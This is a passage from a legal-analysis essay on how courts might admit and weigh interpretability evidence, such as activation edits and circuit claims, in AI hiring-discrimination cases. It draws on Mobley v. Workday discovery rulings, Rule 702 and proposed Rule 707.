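An opposing expert with the same model can test the edit claim by making the same edit, rerunning the applications and counting the decisions. The expert can only partly test the circuit claim. They can disable the circuit and see whether the model now accepts the applicant, but disabling other components might have the same result. The circuit claim also assumes that the model made the decision. If a recruiter saw a low score and turned the applicant down, no experiment on activations can show what the recruiter would have done with a higher score.

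Researchers have published both kinds of method, which helps both claims, but probably nobody has reviewed the expert's analysis of this employer's model. An opponent can also use the literature in cross-examination, for example by citing Miller and colleagues' finding that a circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

The edit claim and the circuit claim differ most on error rates. For the edit claim, the expert can give a confidence interval for the reduction and report how often a search with shuffled racial labels does as well. The circuit claim has no comparable figure. Mahale's flip rate of 73 percent measures disagreement between analyses, not error, but a judge would still find it hard to ignore.

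Neither claim has a settled protocol, though both sides could partly make up for that by agreeing on a plan in advance. Interpretability researchers broadly accept that editing activations can change a model's decisions, but they disagree about whether a behavior has one circuit or many. An expert who testifies about "the" circuit therefore takes a side in an open dispute.

The testimony must also fit the question before the court. The edit claim fits a dispute over whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. It fits poorly when the question is why one applicant was rejected, because it describes an average over many applications. The circuit claim addresses the individual case, but the experiments behind it usually support a much weaker conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the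 conclusion is too great. A judge could exclude an expert's opinion on that ground if the expert found that certain attention heads carry two thirds of a name's effect on the logits and concluded that those heads are why the applicant was rejected.

A judge can also admit only part of an analysis. The judge might let the expert testify that replacing a head's output lowered the lead of "yes" by 0.2 logits, but not that this was the reason for the rejection. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, and an opponent could use the rule to object to a label such as "race neuron". That danger is smaller in a disparate impact case under Title VII, which a judge normally decides without a jury.

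### Flaws that reduce weight

A court can admit evidence and still find it unpersuasive. The leading discrimination case on imperfect statistics is *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), about the pay of Black agents in North Carolina's agricultural extension service. The plaintiffs' expert used a regression to show that in 1974 the average Black agent earned $331 a year less than a White agent with the same job title, education and tenure. The court of appeals rejected the analysis because it left out other variables that might affect pay. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that such an omission normally affects how much a regression proves, not whether a court may consider it. The plaintiffs only had to show that discrimination was more likely than not. The Supreme Court added that some regressions are so incomplete that they are irrelevant.

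A plaintiff whose expert tested an edit on applications for nursing and accounting jobs, but not for sales jobs, would cite *Bazemore* to argue that the omission affects the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. The employer could question the omission on cross-examination or run the missing test itself. It could also cite the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, which rulemakers adopted to correct courts that had treated the sufficiency of an expert's data as a matter of weight. The judge now has to find the data sufficient before the expert testifies. Leaving out one type of job would probably still affect only the weight of the evidence, but a judge might exclude the testimony if the expert tested the edit only on invented résumés that look nothing like the employer's real applications.

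Judges can get help with such questions from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies publish. The fourth edition, released at the end of 2025, includes a guide to artificial intelligence. The previous edition's guides to statistics and regression already advised judges to ask whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, whether it measures what it is supposed to, how many tests the expert ran, and whether the results hold under reasonable changes to the method. These questions suit route evidence well. The expert behind the edit claim can answer all four by reporting every variant of the edit. The last question is the hardest to answer for the circuit claim.

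British employment tribunals are not bound by the ordinary rules on admissibility, so the same weaknesses would mostly affect how much a tribunal relied on the evidence.

### Tools that the expert cannot explain

Interpretability experts often use AI in their analysis. They may have one language model label the neurons of another, or sort thousands of written explanations. Two rulings in the papers of the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) show how this can go wrong.

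In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware, a damages expert used two commercial tools to rate the importance of patents. He could not explain how one calculated its scores. He understood the other, but gave its inputs equal weight without any reason connecting them to a patent's value. The court excluded his testimony. An expert on circuits could make similar mistakes by relying on automatic labels without knowing how the labeling system produced them, or by choosing a cutoff for the circuit's size without a reason.

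In *Matter of Weber*, a New York court considered testimony from an expert who had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot. He could not remember his prompt or say what sources Copilot had used. When the court entered one prompt into Copilot repeatedly, it got a different figure each time. An expert who uses a language model to label features should therefore record the model version, the prompts and every output, and repeat the labeling to test whether the labels stay the same.

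Proposed Rule 707 would have let a court admit machine-generated evidence without an expert witness only if the output met the four requirements of Rule 702. This would have covered, for example, an employer who buys an auditing product that prints "no racial features detected" and offers the printout through a personnel manager who only ran the software. The rule would have applied only to output that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it, and it exempted simple scientific instruments. The draft note warned that a party would find the standards difficult and sometimes impossible to meet without an expert, who might be needed to establish an error rate or show that the data were not biased. It also suggested telling jurors not to assume that output is reliable or unreliable because a machine produced it.

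The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the proposal, sent a 13-page letter arguing that existing rules were enough, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought it too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would backfire by encouraging parties to introduce unreliable evidence, presumably because its text seemed to approve of doing without an expert.

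On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It planned to gather more input, including at a small conference in the fall, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Proskauer reports that in early June the committee's supervising body sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is now more than three years from taking effect.

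The delay matters little to a plaintiff or employer whose expert traces a route and testifies about it, because Rule 702 already covers that testimony. The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its papers, likewise concluded from *Jackson* and *Weber* that an expert cannot give an opinion based on an AI tool without showing that the tool is reliable.

### What the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* could obtain

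The rules of evidence matter only if the expert has something to analyze. The Workday litigation shows how hard it can be to get even basic data.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. His case now also includes claims by women. According to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, some rejections came within hours of an application, and the plaintiffs argue that Morehouse College on his résumé could have indicated his race. Karvonen and Marks included Morehouse among the colleges in their test of racial cues. The open models they studied favored its graduates, so their result is not evidence that Workday's software disfavored them. But the same experiment on Workday's models would bear directly on the allegation.

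Workday does not employ the people its customers reject. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", because the employers had plausibly delegated to it the job of advancing and rejecting candidates. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

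On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in a federal court in northern California, preliminarily certified a nationwide collective of applicants aged 40 and over. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) mainly allowed other applicants to receive notice of the suit and join it. The plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations at this stage. Judge Lin found that they could use common evidence to address whether the system disadvantages older applicants, even though applicants' qualifications and employers' use of the recommendations varied. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An auditor could test that output without tracing what happens to it afterward.

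On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, but she dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to amend them (HR Dive, 2026). The plaintiffs amended, and on June 22 she let those claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the disability claim now alleges that the software can use signs such as medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment as proxies for illness. She dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff, because she had not given permission to add either.

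A claim about proxies is the kind that internal evidence might help to prove, but the plaintiffs had already lost a dispute over much more ordinary material. In a discovery order filed on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on three requests, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe:

| The plaintiffs asked for | Ruling | Reason |
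|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias tests | Denied | Attorney-client privilege |
| Customers' data on applicants | Denied | The plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled the data |
| Workday's reports to federal agencies on its own workforce | Granted | Workday uses the same tools, so the reports bear on what it knew about disparities |

The request for bias tests covered the data, code and results. The plaintiffs argued that privilege protects communications with lawyers, not facts, and that having a lawyer supervise engineers does not turn technical work into legal advice. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Judge Beeler agreed that a lawyer's direction alone would not be enough to establish privilege. But Workday had said that its lawyers chose the data for the tests, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had never submitted the results to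 a regulator. Choices about what data to compile and how to analyze them can reveal a lawyer's thinking even when the raw data are not privileged.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a fact sheet. Judge Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the litigation was not enough. If Workday used favorable results to defend itself in court, it would risk having to disclose the data behind them. On June 24, Judge Lin left the order in place.

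Workday did not have to produce its customers' data because Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to produce only what is in its possession, custody or control. Under Workday's contract, customers own their content (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution.

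### The state of the case in November 2026

The plaintiffs asked the court in September to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed the motion on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that for most of them there is no evidence its AI features ever scored or ranked their applications. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

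If Workday's account is right, the plaintiffs still lack the records that would show who was scored and how the scores differed by age, and an expert's testimony about attention heads could not replace them.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a weak argument about causation, because most applicants would be rejected whether or not the software scored them. Columbus' BIN 1230 cites figures from the plaintiffs showing that employers made about one job offer for every thirteen applications through Workday's platform in 2024. The useful comparison is between the rejection rates of older and younger applicants within each group of employers.

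### What a request for weights would involve

The reasoning in the May order suggests how a court might treat weights and activations, though the order did not address them. A vendor controls the weights of a model it built, so the objection that defeated the request for customers' data would not apply. The vendor would argue that the weights are a trade secret and that producing them would be disproportionate to their value as evidence. A court can address the secrecy concern with a protective order that restricts who may see the weights. The proportionality objection is harder to answer, because the plaintiff has to explain what the weights would prove that a paired test would not.

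Activations usually exist only while the model is running, so a vendor may have none on file. The expert has to produce them by running real applications through the model with the employer's prompt and settings. A plaintiff who obtained the model's weights but not the applicants' data would have to use invented résumés, and the employer would object under Rule 702 that these do not resemble the applications it received.

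Several companies may also hold parts of the system. Workday says that two companies built the three features in dispute, using different data, and that each customer configures them. An expert would have to trace each feature separately. If a vendor builds its product on a private model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the vendor may not have the weights, and the plaintiff would have to subpoena a company outside the lawsuit.

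Privilege would also affect internal analyses. A vendor whose lawyers choose the applications and commission a search for racial features could probably keep the results confidential on the same grounds as Workday, but it could not then safely use them in its defense. Privilege does not stop a plaintiff's expert from running a new analysis, which is one reason access to the model matters more than access to the vendor's tests.

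### A three-step test for access

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) explain that plaintiffs need evidence to justify a request for access, but need access to get that evidence. The closest precedents concern TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples in criminal cases. Defendants sought its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused in 21.

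In one of the exceptions, *State v. Pickett* (2021) in New Jersey, the defense pointed to a similar program, FST, whose code another court had ordered disclosed. An audit of that code found that FST dropped weakly informative parts of the DNA, which was not apparent from its documentation and could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The comparison with language models is only partial, because a programmer can read source code but can learn almost nothing from a model's weights without running experiments on them.

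Cen and colleagues propose a test in three steps for deciding such disputes:

1. *Asymmetry.* The court compares what each side has, including models, data, documents, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The request fails if the plaintiff could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. *Justification.* The court compares the benefit and risk of the requested access with those of a baseline, the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the elements of the claim.
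3. *Alternatives.* The company may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it is functionally equivalent and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

The second step requires that

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

For a hiring system, they suggest that the baseline might be the ability to query the model, information on how the employer uses it (such as the prompt), and possibly a sample of applications. A paired test or a comparison of selection rates needs nothing more. Their baseline does not include the model's weights, and in a copyright example they expect a request for weights to fail.

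Some invented figures show why the form of access matters. Suppose the baseline is worth $200,000 to the plaintiff and exposes the vendor to an expected loss of $50,000, a ratio of 4. A copy of the weights is worth $500,000 to the plaintiff, but a leak would be so costly that the vendor's expected loss is $1 million. The ratio is 0.5, so that request fails. If the plaintiff's expert instead runs agreed experiments on the vendor's machines and takes away only the results, the benefit might be $450,000 and the expected loss $90,000. That ratio is 5, so the request passes.

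In practice, nobody could reliably estimate these quantities. The definition of benefit is also a problem, because Cen and colleagues measure it by what the plaintiff would have to spend to recreate the access. Recreating a large model could cost many millions of dollars even if its weights were useless as evidence. A judge would do better to ask what the proposed experiment could establish.

The first step may be the greater obstacle to route evidence. A plaintiff who can query the model and has the employer's applications can often prove a disparity, or show that changing a name changes the decision, without further access. A request for the weights would then fail at that step unless the plaintiff needed something that outputs cannot supply, such as an edited model to offer as a less discriminatory alternative, or evidence that the model treats a college or a career gap as a sign of a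 protected attribute.

Companies also argue that the software did not make the decision. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a suit by Black homeowners over insurance claims, the insurer said that employees handled claims individually. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the insurer said that its model for predicting care only guided physicians. Plaintiffs can answer this defense with logs that show how often people departed from the model's recommendation, but not with internal access to the model.

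### Models that have changed or disappeared

A lawsuit can take years, and vendors replace models much faster. The age-discrimination collective in the Workday case goes back to September 2020, but Workday acquired two of the three disputed features only in 2024. The plaintiffs have complained that the company did not keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024) concerned software that immigration officers used to process visa applications, and the authorities had deleted the relevant spreadsheets daily.

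To repeat an old decision, an expert needs the exact weights, the prompt, the application as the model received it, and the settings that control randomness. Patching also requires the code that splits text into tokens, and even small differences in software can change a close result. A company that expects litigation must preserve relevant evidence, and under Rule 37(e) a court can penalize the loss of electronic information. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavorable, require proof that the company intended to deprive the other side of it. Replacing an old model in the ordinary course of business would rarely meet that standard.

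If the original model is gone, the expert may have to test its successor and argue that the two behave alike. This is easier to argue for outputs than for routes, because the expert can compare the successor's scores with the old scores in the employer's records, but there will usually be no old activations to compare. Chandna and colleagues found that further training could change the important connections while the bias stayed the same, so matching scores would not show that the successor uses the same route. Cen and colleagues suggest that when running a retired model is too costly, the company could offer other evidence that serves the same purpose, but there may be no such substitute for route evidence.

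### What each use would demand

The standard that route evidence has to meet rises with what depends on it:

1. *Internal monitoring.* A company can probe or patch its own model without satisfying any rule of evidence. A false alarm costs it a few more paired tests. It does need to keep the model version and prompt with each result, and to decide beforehand whether the work is for legal advice or ordinary business, because that may determine whether a plaintiff can see it.
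2. *Supervisory inquiry.* A bank supervisor could use an internal signal to decide which lenders to question or which tests to order. The signal should come from edits of realistic size, with random controls, and the lender should have a chance to repeat the analysis. The supervisor would need evidence from outputs before finding a violation.
3. *A lead in litigation.* An expert might find that a screener responds to career gaps much as it does to statements about parenthood, then design paired tests around that cue. If those tests succeed, the plaintiff can rely on them alone. The expert mainly needs access to the model early enough, probably in a supervised setting.
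4. *A less discriminatory alternative.* The plaintiff offers an edited model. The expert must show on held-out applications that the edit reduces the disparity, with error bars, and that the edited model picks workers as well as the original. That requires data on job performance, which only employers have.
5. *Corroboration.* A party already has a paired test or a gap in selection rates and uses internal evidence to explain it, for instance by showing that a college acted as a racial cue. The expert should have followed the two-team protocol described earlier, and the testimony should stop at what the intervention changed.
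6. *Sole proof of liability.* The plaintiff has no disparity and no changed decision to show, only a route. The expert would need the exact model and application, a label for the route that holds up on new cases, a known error rate, and proof that the route changed this applicant's result under ordinary conditions. But the last of these could come from rerunning the application with the cue changed, and a plaintiff who can do that no longer depends on the route alone.
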